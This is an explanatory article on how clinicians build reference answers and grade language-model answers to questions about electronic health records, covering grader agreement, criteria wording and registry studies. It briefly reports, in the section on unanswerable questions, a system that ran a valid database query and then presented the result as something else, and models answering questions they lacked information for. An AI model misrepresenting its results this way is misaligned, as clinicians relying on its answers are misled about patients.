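# How clinicians grade AI answers to questions about patient records: correctness, agreement between graders and hospital safety

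## Questions put to patient records, and why clinicians grade the answers

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital record of one patient's notes, test results, orders, medications and reports, often going back many years. Several large hospitals now let their staff type a question about a patient in ordinary language and get an answer that a language model has written from that record. A patient-record question, such as "Has she had any chemotherapy recently?", is one whose answer someone must find in, or work out from, a single patient's record.

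A fluent wrong answer looks much like a correct one, and the only way to tell them apart is to compare them with the patient's record. Hospitals and researchers therefore ask clinicians to check samples of answers and mark them, in the simplest scheme as correct or incorrect. Much of the evidence on how well these tools work comes from these marks. However, clinicians often disagree about the same answer, and marking an answer "correct" does not establish what would happen to a patient whose doctor relied on it.

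### What a record contains and why it is slow to search

Part of a patient record is structured. Diagnoses, medications and laboratory values are stored in database fields under standard codes, so software can look them up easily. The rest is mostly text that one clinician wrote for another, along with scans and other images. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2024), who reviewed 47 papers for *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, point out that information can be missing or inconsistent and that clinicians abbreviate freely, so that "pt" can mean the patient or physical therapy.

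The coded fields and the notes also don't fully match. Doctors used to write a diagnosis once, in the note. Now they also have to enter it in a coded field, and Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, observe that the coded fields are often incomplete. A condition missing from the coded diagnoses may well appear in a letter from three years ago.

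Patient records are also long. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already on file each time an adult arrived at the emergency departments of one US health system. In 2006, the year the system began using its electronic record, the median was 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 it was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five had notes longer than *Moby Dick*. Those counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports, which the software files elsewhere, and everything from other hospitals. An emergency physician who takes on three new patients an hour has about twenty minutes to read each patient's record, examine and treat the patient, and do the paperwork. Filters help, but Patterson and colleagues point out that they can also hide the entry the physician needs.

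Clinicians have and use more time when they prepare for a planned appointment. Staff at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation found in *Scout learning and coming into focus* that compiling a new patient's information can take up to two hours. They add that many providers still work with faxes, scans and paper alongside the digital record.

### How a language model answers from a record

A language model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most direct way to answer a question about a patient record is to put the record into the window with the question. ChatEHR, the tool described in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), does this with the part of the record that matches the time range and data types the user chooses. If the text is too long for the window,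 the software splits it into chunks for the model to process in parallel. Records are usually long, and only about 35% of queries came to fewer than 120,000 tokens.

The alternative is retrieval, in which software selects parts of the record and the model receives only those. At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, the software sends the model each question with a short block of dated facts from the structured fields (allergies, chronic conditions, medications, immunisations). It then adds up to twenty of the hospital's own clinical documents, stopping at 50,000 characters. That is perhaps 8,000 words, a small fraction of the median chart that Patterson and colleagues measured. Duke's tool, Scout, leaves more of the selection to the model, which plans its own searches of notes, results and uploaded documents and links each statement to its source.

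These designs can fail at different steps. A model with the whole record in its context window may still overlook or misread the sentence that matters, while with retrieval, the model may never receive that sentence. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which happened.

All of these tools are in daily use or were in 2025. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers on 9 September 2025, and 1,075 trained users had about 23,000 sessions in the first three months. Stanford monitors these sessions through logs and user feedback. Duke began a pilot of Scout the same month. Gao, Balu and colleagues report in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* that more than 200 people used it over 6,600 times by the end of the year. A separate trial measured the time it saved. The Brussels assistant, which runs the open model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's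 own server, went from 28 pilot physicians to 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in five months of hospital-wide use. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* that hospitals could link ChatGPT to records held in Epic, a widely used record system, so that clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit.

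Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes a separate product for patients, a section of the consumer ChatGPT to which people can connect their own medical records. It launched in January 2026.

### How these questions differ from exam questions

Language models score very well on medical exams, but those scores don't show that they can answer questions about a patient's record. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in a paragraph and offers a handful of options, so scoring it takes only a list of correct letters. Sarvesh Soni and Dina Demner-Fushman, of the US National Library of Medicine, warn in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (2026) that a model can sometimes reach the right option through quirks of the format or superficial patterns, which inflates its score. Even a fair exam score measures knowledge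 of medicine, not the ability to find out what happened to a particular patient, which a question about that patient's record requires.

General medical questions also differ in that a system can compare many articles and give weight to the consensus, for example on whether fatigue is a side effect of a certain drug. Bardhan and colleagues note that this technique doesn't work for a patient's record. There is only one record, and when two entries conflict, somebody has to work out which is right. Privacy law also keeps most records from outside researchers, so much of the published work relies on a few public collections of records with the identifying details removed.

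### The case of the antibiotics

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) presents ArchEHR-QA, a set of 134 cases. Each case pairs a real question that a patient or relative posted on a public health forum with the discharge summary of a different, de-identified patient whose story fitted the question. Soni and Demner-Fushman made small edits to questions that didn't agree with the summary.

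In the antibiotics case, a relative writes about an 88-year-old mother with no heart problems who hit her head and went into hospital. She spent time in intensive care but didn't need a breathing tube. Her blood count and blood pressure were normal, and she was eating and breathing on her own. She received antibiotics during the stay, and the relative asks whether they were necessary.

Two of the eight numbered lines in the discharge summary excerpt matter. They record that staff noticed the patient's oxygen levels were lower than they would like and took a chest X-ray, which indicated that she was developing pneumonia. Staff started intravenous antibiotics right away, and she improved. The other lines cover her move from intensive care to the neurology ward, her relatively stable brain scans, and a planned short stay in rehabilitation.

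A clinician then wrote the reference answer to compare all the others with. It gives a lung infection as the reason for the antibiotics, describes the low oxygen, the X-ray, the pneumonia, the intravenous treatment and the improvement, and concludes that the antibiotics were necessary.

Even in this easy case, the clinician's answer doesn't fully match the note. Before anyone answered, the researchers and a clinician had restated the relative's question as "Why was she given antibiotics during her hospital stay?" The note answers that question. The excerpt contains no judgement about whether the drugs were *necessary*, but the clinician makes one in the answer, which most doctors would probably consider sensible. The clinician also makes a smaller mistake by writing that the patient improved right away, when according to the note it was the treatment that started right away.

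### Why software cannot simply match the words

A program can grade answers to some patient-record questions by matching text. If the question is about a patient's nitroglycerin dose and the record lists 40 mg, the program can check the answer for "40 mg". No such string identifies a correct answer to the antibiotics question. The clinician's answer opens with "a lung infection", but an answer that opens with "pneumonia" is just as good. Checking for "pneumonia" would not help much, since an answer denying that she had pneumonia would also contain the word.

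Researchers have long used softer measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. In the 2025 preprint of *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman used such measures to compare three open models' answers with the clinicians' answers. Llama 4, a Meta model that newer ones have since overtaken, got a BLEU score of 6.7 out of 100 with its best method. A crude program that pasted together the note sentences most similar to the question got the same score. Yet when the researchers read a selection of Llama 4's highest- and lowest-scoring answers, they found that most captured the core of what the clinician wrote.

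Word overlap gives some information about how whole systems rank. In 2025, for the evaluation study, Soni and Demner-Fushman collected answers from 28 systems to 100 of the cases and had three medical students judge every answer. They ranked the systems by how well the students judged them to answer the question, then compared that ranking with rankings by word overlap, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Overlap with the clinicians' answers, measured by one version of ROUGE, gave 0.44. Overlap with the question and the key sentences of the note, measured by BLEU, gave −0.39, so systems that stuck closest to that wording tended to rank lower, probably because many of the worst answers restated the note without addressing the question. Even a measure that ranks 28 systems tolerably well is a poor guide to the quality of any single answer, which is what a doctor at the bedside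 has.

So people have to read the answers, and they need enough medical training to understand both the answer and the record. This work is slow, and the evaluation study required 25,200 separate judgements.

### The terms that graders use

A *grader* is a person who judges an answer. A *reference answer* is one that experts wrote or agreed on from the record, such as the clinician's answer about the antibiotics, as a standard for judging other answers. A *criterion* is a stated quality that graders judge, such as whether the answer is complete or supported by the record. A *binary label* is a grade with two possible values, such as correct or incorrect, or safe or unsafe. *Kappa* measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

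The last term, *claim*, means a single checkable statement within an answer. Llama 4's answer to the antibiotics question shows why graders need it. The model said that the antibiotics were for pneumonia, that a chest X-ray had revealed the pneumonia, that the X-ray had also shown low oxygen, that treatment began at once and that the mother got better. The answer makes about five claims, and four agree with the note. The claim that the X-ray showed low oxygen is wrong, because staff ordered the X-ray after they had seen the low oxygen, and an X-ray cannot measure oxygen. Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed this answer by hand and recorded that it answered the question but that the note refuted part of it.

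An *unsupported claim* is one that the record contradicts or does not contain. An *omission* is something in the record that the answer needed but left out. In another ArchEHR-QA case, the question was whether a woman with liver disease was getting any treatment for her swelling. Llama 4 listed her drugs and doses accurately but left out the procedure in which doctors had drained fluid from her chest.

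A grader limited to a binary label must call the whole antibiotics answer correct or incorrect, even though it gave the relative the right reason and also made a false statement about an X-ray. Two careful clinicians could easily disagree on the label even if both read the note correctly. It is also unclear what either label would imply about harm. The X-ray error would probably hurt nobody, but an error of the same size in a drug dose might. Hospitals still have to interpret figures built from such labels, like OpenAI's statement that physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's record-based responses safe. To do that, they first need to know when they can trust a label of "correct" and how much it establishes about whether the tool is safe to use on patients.

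## Establishing what the record says before any answer is graded

A grader who starts from the model's answer is likely to look only for lines in the record that support it. It is safer to work out the answer from the record and write it down before reading the model's answer. Making this reference answer takes five steps: choosing the question, setting the date on which it is assumed to be asked, deciding which documents count, having two people answer independently, and reconciling their answers. Clinicians' time is expensive, so many studies shorten or skip a step, and each shortcut affects the accuracy figures.

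### Choosing the questions

Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023), in *MEDALIGN*, asked clinicians at Stanford to picture a typical case from their daily practice and write an instruction for an AI assistant that could read the record. Fifteen clinicians from seven specialties wrote 1,314 instructions, and 983 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. To protect privacy, the clinicians wrote without opening anyone's record, so the researchers then had to find a real patient to fit each instruction. For the 407 instructions that applied to patients generally, they searched a pool of 77,200 patients and found a suitable patient among the five closest matches for 303 instructions.

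A cheaper method is to have a model write the questions. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each patient's hospital admission note and facts from earlier notes, and had it write questions the admitting doctor might have asked. Physicians judged 83.7% of the 675 questions clinically relevant, but only 73.3% realistically phrased. A writer who already knows the answer, human or model, easily reveals it in the question. The question-writing instructions in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) include a good test for this, which is whether a clinician who hasn't read that part of the notes could ask the question without knowing the answer.

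### Fixing the date and the documents

The answer to "What is the patient's last creatinine?", one of the MedAlign instructions, can change every time the laboratory reports a new result. Fleming and colleagues therefore gave each question a *time anchor*, the moment at which it is assumed to be asked, and set it at the latest timestamp in the record. Cahoon and colleagues set theirs at the time of the admission note and counted only notes written before it, which is closer to what an admitting doctor could have known. Graders need to keep to the same anchor, because one who reads past it may mark a good answer wrong based on a result that arrived the next day.

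The choice of documents matters just as much, because a reference answer holds only for the documents used to write it. Cahoon and colleagues did not accept the admission note as evidence, because a model could have copied its summary instead of searching the older notes. They also left out structured data such as laboratory values and medication lists. The reference answers in ArchEHR-QA, the collection that includes the antibiotics case, are based on excerpts from a single discharge summary. If a hospital's tool also reads pharmacy orders, it may produce a true statement that a grader with only the notes would call unsupported.

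### Writing and reconciling the answer

Ideally, two people read the record separately, and each writes an answer without seeing the other's or the model's. They then compare answers, return to the documents to resolve any differences, and agree on one answer. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry*, followed this procedure with certified abstractors, who are trained to read patient records and enter the facts in a registry. The procedure catches slips and also measures how often two competent readers get different answers from the same record.

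Soni and Demner-Fushman made the ArchEHR-QA answers in sequence instead. They labelled each sentence of the note excerpts as essential, supplementary or not relevant to the question. Clinicians then changed 797 of the 3,450 labels and wrote answers of about 75 words. Finally, Demner-Fushman, a physician, changed 576 labels and revised the answers, keeping about 81% of the clinicians' wording. These numbers measure how much each reader changed earlier work, and two people starting afresh would probably have differed more. The guidelines told clinicians not to infer anything that the discharge summary didn't state, but the answers still included the verdict that the antibiotics were necessary. The answer about a man with a ruptured aorta also said that surgeons must repair such a rupture immediately "or the patient will die", which is medically sound but isn't in the excerpt.

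Cahoon and colleagues had the model write both the questions and the answers, and two physicians checked each pair. The physicians judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the record and 89.8% complete. The researchers kept a pair if at least one physician found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant, so some of the 508 final questions may have reference answers that the other physician objected to.

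Reference answers generated by software with little human checking can be badly flawed. In *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), a program that classifies statements in clinical notes generated the first reference answers for 400 questions, and a physician corrected 54 of the answers. Stinard, an emergency physician, later audited 120 questions and found 56% of the reference answers defective. Two outside physicians reviewed 100 items and put the share at 61% to 64%. The program had interpreted "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a past condition, whereas clinicians use the phrase for one the patient still has. In eight other questions, it had attributed a relative's disease to the patient. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 59% of the time when the reference answer was wrong, so automated scoring against those references would have marked many correct answers as errors.

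A small audit can expose errors in reference answers. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three clinicians each checked the same 100 of the 1,500 reference answers, marking them correct, incorrect or uncertain. Each clinician marked 93 to 98 of them correct.

### Conflicting documents and ambiguous questions

Careful readers can still disagree, partly because of the documents in the record. In a pilot on three patients, Matheson and colleagues had a model list every source in the record that might answer a given question. It listed about 15 sources for a question on demographics and 89 for one on medical history or risk factors, but it could answer from only 42% of the sources on history and risk factors. Some sources contradict each other, and many others repeat the same information because clinicians copy text from one note into the next. Ten notes that list a heart attack may all go back to one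 sentence from years ago, so counting mentions is a poor way to settle a conflict. Cahoon and colleagues kept only the latest mention of each fact, which removes the repetition but can put a recent date on an old finding. When a statement matters, the reader has to trace it back to the original test report or operation note.

The question itself can also leave unclear how much a complete answer should include. Three of the MedAlign clinicians wrote reference answers to "Has she ever been on a statin before?" One wrote that she had taken pravastatin and simvastatin. Another added that she stopped them because of muscle pain and because they didn't work. The third listed four statins with the side effects of each. All three answers mean "yes", but they differ in how much detail they include and in how many drugs they say she had tried. A model that replied "Yes, pravastatin and simvastatin"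 would match the first reference answer but omit two of the four statins in the third.

Questions about patient records often have more than one valid reading. Cahoon and colleagues took 100 of their questions, had a model write narrower versions that specified, for example, a period or a clinical focus, and asked four physicians which were valid readings of the original. Eighty-seven questions had at least one more valid reading, and those had about three each. The researchers then rescored nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, using the reference answer that best suited each response. The share of reference facts that the responses contained rose by 0.12, a relative increase of about 31%. Taking the best of several scores can only raise the result, so this increase is an upper limit on the unfairness of a single reference answer. The best and worst systems kept their places,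 but one in the middle rose from tenth to fourth.

Sixteen cardiologists wrote the items for *CardioBench* (2026), two senior colleagues reviewed them, and the team revised or dropped any item with "multiple equally defensible answers". This makes grading simpler, but it means the scores apply to clear questions, while doctors at work also ask many unclear ones. A hospital testing its own tool can keep the unclear questions and write a reference answer for each accepted interpretation.

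### Questions that the record cannot answer

If the record doesn't contain the information needed, the reference answer should state this in advance, so that a model gets credit for declining to answer and none for a lucky guess. Before writing an answer, the MedAlign clinicians had to decide whether the instruction made sense for the patient (a request for an infant's smoking history would not) and whether the record contained everything needed. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers general questions, separates missing context from unclear intent, and graders of patient-record questions could usefully do the same. Fetching more documents may supply a missing fact, but an unclear question has to go back to the person who asked it.

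Graders also need to separate "not documented" from "no". If no note mentions a statin, the reference answer is that the record shows no statin, though the patient may have taken one elsewhere. Registries often don't make this distinction. Reeves, Mullard and Wehner (2008), in *Inter-rater reliability of data elements from a prototype*, compared two sets of entries for patients in a Michigan stroke registry and counted "no", "unknown" and "not documented" all as negative. That works for tallying treatments across a state, but it could mislead a doctor asking about one patient.

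Confirming that an answer is missing from a record is harder than finding one that is there. The three computer science students who checked the unanswerable questions for *SCARE* (2025) were using a database, so they could look at the list of columns and see that one didn't exist. They kept only the questions on which all three agreed. But when a patient has 400 notes, someone has to search all of them to confirm that the answer is missing.

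Marking also has to be strict. In *M3* (2025), evaluators gave 100 unanswerable database questions to a system running the open model gpt-oss-20B and counted every reply except a refusal as an error. In 12 cases the system had run a valid query on real data and then presented the result as something else. A grader who checked only that the numbers came from the database would pass these replies.

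Models answer unanswerable questions more often when they are given more of the patient's record. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) has 1,500 questions, based on dialogues derived from patient records, whose only correct answer is "insufficient information". Given the full history, GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, answered anyway 30% of the time, a Claude Sonnet model 25% and a Claude Haiku model 9%. Given only the last visit, the rates fell to about 10%, 7% and 1%. A longer record probably contains more facts that resemble the missing one. A hospital will miss this failure if its test has no unanswerable questions.

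### How physicians graded MedAlign

In Fleming and colleagues' 2023 study, nine physicians graded six model set-ups on the 303 questions that had reference answers, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They marked an answer incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate given the record, contained an error that would change the clinical interpretation, or didn't address the instruction, and marked all others correct. GPT-4 was correct on 65.0% of the questions when it worked through the whole record in chunks, 60.1% with a 32,000-token window and 51.8% with a 2,000-token one. Three small open models scored between 31.7% and 35.0%. All of these models are long out of date, but later work builds on the study's methods.

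Part of the gap comes from technical restrictions that have little to do with reading ability. A content filter blocked GPT-4 on 44 of the questions, apparently because of anatomical descriptions in the records, and the researchers counted the resulting error messages as incorrect answers. Excluding those questions raises the score of GPT-4 with the 32,000-token window from 60.1% to 69.9%. Four in five records were also too long for that window, so the model often saw only the latest part of a record.

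Each physician reviewed 49 questions on average. Of the 303 questions, 50 had three reviewers, and most of the rest had only one, who alone decided whether an answer was correct. Fleming and colleagues reported agreement only for a separate task, in which the physicians ranked the six answers to a question from best to worst. The average correlation between two physicians' rankings was 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving ties aside, two physicians would put a pair of answers in the same order about 72% of the time. The rates of 31.7% to 65.0% depend on the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and it is unknown how often the physicians would have agreed on those.

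### The cardiac registry study

Matheson and colleagues' study, from August 2026, is a more careful attempt to establish the correct answers before grading. Hospitals in the United States report heart procedures to national registries run by the American College of Cardiology, each with a long list of standard questions about the patient. These questions are about patient records, but their answers are mostly coded values, dates and numbers, so the researchers could score by matching instead of having clinicians judge free text.

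The pilot used the registry for implanted heart-rhythm devices, with 168 questions and three patients at one hospital. The main test used the registry for cardiac catheterisation and coronary stenting, with 232 questions and 25 patients at another hospital. Two abstractors answered every question independently, agreed about 98% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion, which produced 4,214 reconciled answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones, though newer models have since surpassed both. For each question, the model received only the document types that abstractors had chosen as relevant, and was told to decline if unsure.

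Of the model's answers, 87% matched the reference exactly, 2% contained the right value along with something else, and 9% were wrong. The model declined to answer only 43 times. Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved. The table gives the model's average accuracy for the 157 questions that had at least 20 answers.

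| Category | What the question asks | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Whether the patient received a drug or had a certain event | 62 | 96.1% |
| Binary clinical presence | Whether the patient has a condition, such as diabetes | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | A detail to copy, such as a date of birth | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory or physiological value | A number, such as creatinine | 10 | 90.1% |
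| Clinical interpretation | A judgement from several sources, such as frailty | 22 | 76.6% |
| Event timing | When something happened, such as arrival | 4 | 62.0% |

The table's last figure, 62% for event timing, is an average of only four questions, on which the model scored 20%, 60%, 80% and 88%. Event timing and clinical interpretation did not differ statistically. It is safer to conclude that the model did much worse on both categories than on the other four, rather than to treat 62% as its accuracy on times.

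Matheson and colleagues also report an accuracy of 89.6% across all answers, and of 84.0% when accuracy is calculated for each of the 232 questions and then averaged. The two figures differ because some questions apply to every patient and others to only a few. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly for all 25 patients, and a hard question correctly for two of the five patients it applies to. It has answered 27 of 30 correctly, or 90%, but its average over the two questions is 70%. In the registry, the 157 common questions averaged 91.5%, so the 75 rarer ones must have averaged about 68%. The 89.6% figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many answers in a typical batch are right. For a doctor with an unusual question, the average per question is a better guide.

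### Whether hard questions have one right answer

The model matched the reference answer in only 3 of 25 cases on why the patient visited the catheterisation laboratory, and in 5 of 25 on arrival time. Matheson and colleagues doubt that these low scores reflect expert disagreement over questions with no single right answer, because the two abstractors agreed 98% of the time. They think it more likely that the documents conflict and that a person can reach the answer by thinking or talking the case through.

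The 98% agreement figure can't support this, because it covers all questions together. Two per cent of 4,214 is about 84 disagreements, and the two hardest questions account for only 50 answers. The abstractors could have disagreed on all 50 and still agreed 98% of the time overall. Matheson and colleagues acknowledge that the many easy questions raise the figure, and they did not record agreement by category. Their definition of clinical interpretation also allows for "reasonable disagreement between trained abstractors".

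Older registry studies measured agreement item by item. Reeves and colleagues had a research nurse repeat hospital abstractors' work on the records of 104 stroke patients. Kappa was above 0.75 for medications at discharge, but only 0.32 for whether the record gave a time for the first brain scan and 0.02 for whether it gave one for the stroke team's consultation. When both readers found a time, their times correlated closely, but the differences between the patient arrival times they recorded had a standard deviation of nearly three hours, so at least a few pairs were far apart.

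Varmdal, Ellekjær and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register*, found an even wider spread in Norway. Two readings of the same 111 patients' records agreed 99.1% of the time on the type of stroke, but 21.8% of the time on whether the patient had got out of bed within 24 hours. *The impact of data quality monitoring of a multicenter prospective registry*, an audit of implanted cardiac devices, found a smaller spread. At least 97.8% of entries in every section matched the source documents, yet kappa for single items went as low as 0.66. Both studies show that overall agreement can be high while agreement on particular items is very poor. They covered different registries and readers, so they can't be used to work out how often Matheson's abstractors disagreed about arrival times.

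Matheson and colleagues' view still has some merit. If experts were split between two readings, a model that picked either one should match the agreed answer fairly often, and 3 in 25 is much worse than that. The model probably differed from the abstractors in a consistent way. It may have misread the records or not known a convention they shared, such as which document to use for the time a patient "arrived". Such a convention gives the registry one right answer, but a doctor who asks when the patient arrived hasn't adopted one and may accept either the triage time or the ambulance handover time.

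The comparison between people and model also favours the people. The 98% measures how well the abstractors matched each other, while the model had to match answers the abstractors had written. The abstractors worked for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study. Two of the four authors also work for Carta, and the other two advise it. An independent team should repeat the work and publish agreement for every question, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

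### When the record is wrong about the patient

A reference answer establishes what the record says, which may be wrong. The model scored only 68% on whether patients had a history of heart attack, and Matheson and colleagues point to the difference between attacks that patients reported and attacks that doctors confirmed. If a patient once told a doctor about a heart attack that was really something else, and later notes copied it, two careful abstractors will both answer "yes". Having them read the record independently catches their own mistakes but not errors in the notes.

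The people who fill in a registry may also know things that the record lacks. In Michigan, the hospital abstractors entered patients as white more often than the research nurse did, and she more often found no race in the record. Some of the hospital's entries may well have been true, but nobody could have confirmed them from the documents. To find out whether a statement in the record is true, someone has to ask the patient, repeat the test or obtain another hospital's files, and graders almost never do this. When they mark an answer correct, they mean that it agrees with the chosen documents as of the chosen date.

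## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

An answer is "correct" in the narrowest sense if it agrees with the chosen documents. A grader may also expect it to be true, medically sound, to the point, complete, up to date and safe to act on. An answer can meet some of these standards and miss others.

### Seven meanings of "correct"

An invented patient, a 70-year-old man, has asthma and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. His January clinic letter lists warfarin, a blood thinner. In March a cardiologist replaced it with apixaban, a newer blood thinner, and in June a surgeon wrote that the patient should stop apixaban two days before an operation. He also takes diltiazem to slow his heart. A nurse recorded his wife's penicillin allergy as his, and nobody has recorded the ibuprofen he buys for his knee.

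If a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and omits the ibuprofen he takes, graders who have only the record would accept the answer that he is allergic to penicillin, which is false. They would reject the answer that he takes ibuprofen, which is true but which the model could only have guessed. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe software that checks statements about a patient and also treats whatever the record contains as the truth. They acknowledge that a misdiagnosis can stay in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one, and that the software may then use the old note as evidence.

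An answer can also be medically sound but wrong about the patient. A model asked what the man takes to slow his heart might name a beta-blocker, a standard choice for atrial fibrillation, although his doctors chose diltiazem. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, count an answer as correct if it "aligns with current medical knowledge". That definition suits the general health questions in their study, but a grader who used it for questions about a patient's record could mark the beta-blocker answer correct.

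At least one study of a tool connected to patient records, *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), defined correctness as accuracy according to evidence-based guidelines. It tested a Mayo Clinic chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Patients used the chatbot between May 2024 and April 2025. Three clinical professionals then graded 85 exchanges on scales from 1 to 3, with a summary of each patient's record beside them. The average scores were 2.9 for correctness, 2.7 for completeness and 2.3 for how well the answer fitted the particular patient. The correctness score is good evidence that the medical content was sound, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot had read each record properly.

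The question of whether the man is on a blood thinner shows how the remaining meanings differ. A tool could print his entire medication history, which is complete but leaves the doctor to find the answer. "Yes, warfarin" answers the question directly and is supported by the January letter, but it is out of date. "Yes, apixaban" is current, but it omits the instruction to stop the drug, which a doctor preparing him for surgery needs. If the tool includes that instruction but dates the surgeon's note 12 June instead of 13 June, it misquotes the record, but the error wouldn't change what any doctor does.

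The physicians who graded MedAlign relied partly on that last idea, since they failed an answer for an error that would change the clinical interpretation. *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines each risk level by what should happen to the text next, from no expert review at the lowest level to a required expert rewrite at the highest. Its physicians mostly graded summaries, simplified reports and translations, and none of the tasks involved answering questions about patient records.

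A grader can check whether the patient's record supports an answer and whether a later entry has replaced the one the model used. The record can't establish whether the answer is true of the patient, so if graders are asked only whether an answer is "true" or "accurate", they will combine record-checking with personal judgement, and some will rely on their own judgement more than others.

### The wording of published criteria

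Soni and Demner-Fushman had medical students grade the ArchEHR-QA answers on three separate criteria. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) presents MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German exam-style questions for which ten physicians judged short answers from five models. Shah and colleagues divided unsupported claims in ChatEHR's output into hallucinations and inaccuracies. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply that division to summaries of records, so clinicians have not used it to grade answers.

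| Scheme and criterion | Label | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| ArchEHR-QA: answers the question | Yes | "a full, direct, and explicit answer to the provided question" |
| ArchEHR-QA: answers the question | Partially | "only a partial answer", or one that "implies, but does not directly state" it |
| ArchEHR-QA: answers the question | No | "does not answer the question directly or indirectly" |
| ArchEHR-QA: uses the evidence | Yes | "At least one assertion is supported by or inferred from the evidence" |
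| ArchEHR-QA: uses the evidence | No | "No assertions in the output use the evidence" |
| ArchEHR-QA: uses the evidence | Refutes | "At least one assertion is refuted by the evidence" |
| ArchEHR-QA: uses general knowledge | Yes | knowledge "in line with or neutral to the question" |
| ArchEHR-QA: uses general knowledge | No | "Does not include any general knowledge" |
| ArchEHR-QA: uses general knowledge | Conflicting | "contradictory or incorrect knowledge (including hallucinations)" |
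| MedQADE | Correct | "medically accurate and sufficiently complete, without false statements" |
| MedQADE | Incorrect | has "factual errors", lacks "information necessary for a complete response", or is "too vague to establish correctness" |
| MedQADE | Abstain | the grader "lacked the specific medical expertise required to judge the answer confidently" |
| ChatEHR: unsupported claim | Hallucination | "cannot be found in or supported by the retrieved source text" |
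| ChatEHR: unsupported claim | Inaccuracy | "explicitly contradicts information present in the source text" |

Under ArchEHR-QA, an answer needs only one statement supported by the note to get a "yes" on evidence. It could include four more that appear nowhere in the note and still get a "yes", provided none of them contradicted it. A student grading the answer could penalise an invented procedure only under general knowledge, where "conflicting" includes hallucinations. If one statement agrees with the note and another contradicts it, both "yes" and "refutes" fit. Soni and Demner-Fushman scored "yes" as 1 and "refutes" as −1 when they ranked systems, so the student's choice determines whether such an answer gets the highest or lowest score.

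MedQADE is much stricter about vagueness and gaps. In the examples that Philipp and colleagues gave their physicians, "O" is an incorrect answer to which blood group is the universal donor, because the correct answer is O negative. "Fat-soluble vitamins" is also incorrect when the question asks which vitamin matters in blood clotting, since the answer is vitamin K. By this standard, "a blood thinner" would be an incorrect reply to a doctor who asks which blood thinner the man takes. An answer more specific than the sample answer is correct.

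The MedQADE physicians saw the sample answer for orientation only and judged from their own knowledge. Judging this way doesn't work for questions about patient records, because a grader can't know from medical training which drug a particular patient takes. The grader needs the record or a reference answer.

ChatEHR's two labels cover only what an answer contains, so a reply that left out the surgeon's instruction would have no unsupported claims. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their software has the same limitation. Aali and colleagues address it by listing missing claims, missing comparisons with earlier findings, and missing context as separate types of error.

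The line between a hallucination and an inaccuracy is also less clear than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues define an inaccuracy as an explicit contradiction, but their instructions to Gemini also counted a change in certainty, such as a "probable" diagnosis that became "definite". Chung and colleagues similarly separate "Not Supported", which covers contradictions and partly supported statements, from "Not Addressed", which covers statements that the record doesn't mention. But in their own illustration, the software labelled a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) "Not Supported" because the notes it had retrieved didn't mention it, which fits their definition of "Not Addressed". A hospital that only wants to know whether a claim has support can merge the two labels and lose little. The distinction mainly helps whoever corrects the text, because a statement missing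 from the record may be new information that a clinician meant to add.

A poor worked example can mislead graders even when the written instructions are careful. In one example from the ArchEHR-QA guidelines, a friend of a woman recovering from meningitis asks if a setback is normal, and the answer explains that viral meningitis can have a fluctuating course. The guidelines grade this "refutes", on the ground that doctors had ruled out viral meningitis and diagnosed aseptic meningitis. But aseptic meningitis means that routine tests found no bacteria, and the usual cause is a virus. The woman's discharge summary even describes hers as "likely caused by a virus", so at worst the answer left out the word "likely". The guidelines also grade the answer "no" for general knowledge, although the remark about a fluctuating course isn't in the note and can only be general knowledge. Students who followed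 this example would fail answers that many doctors would accept.

### Grading the antibiotics answers

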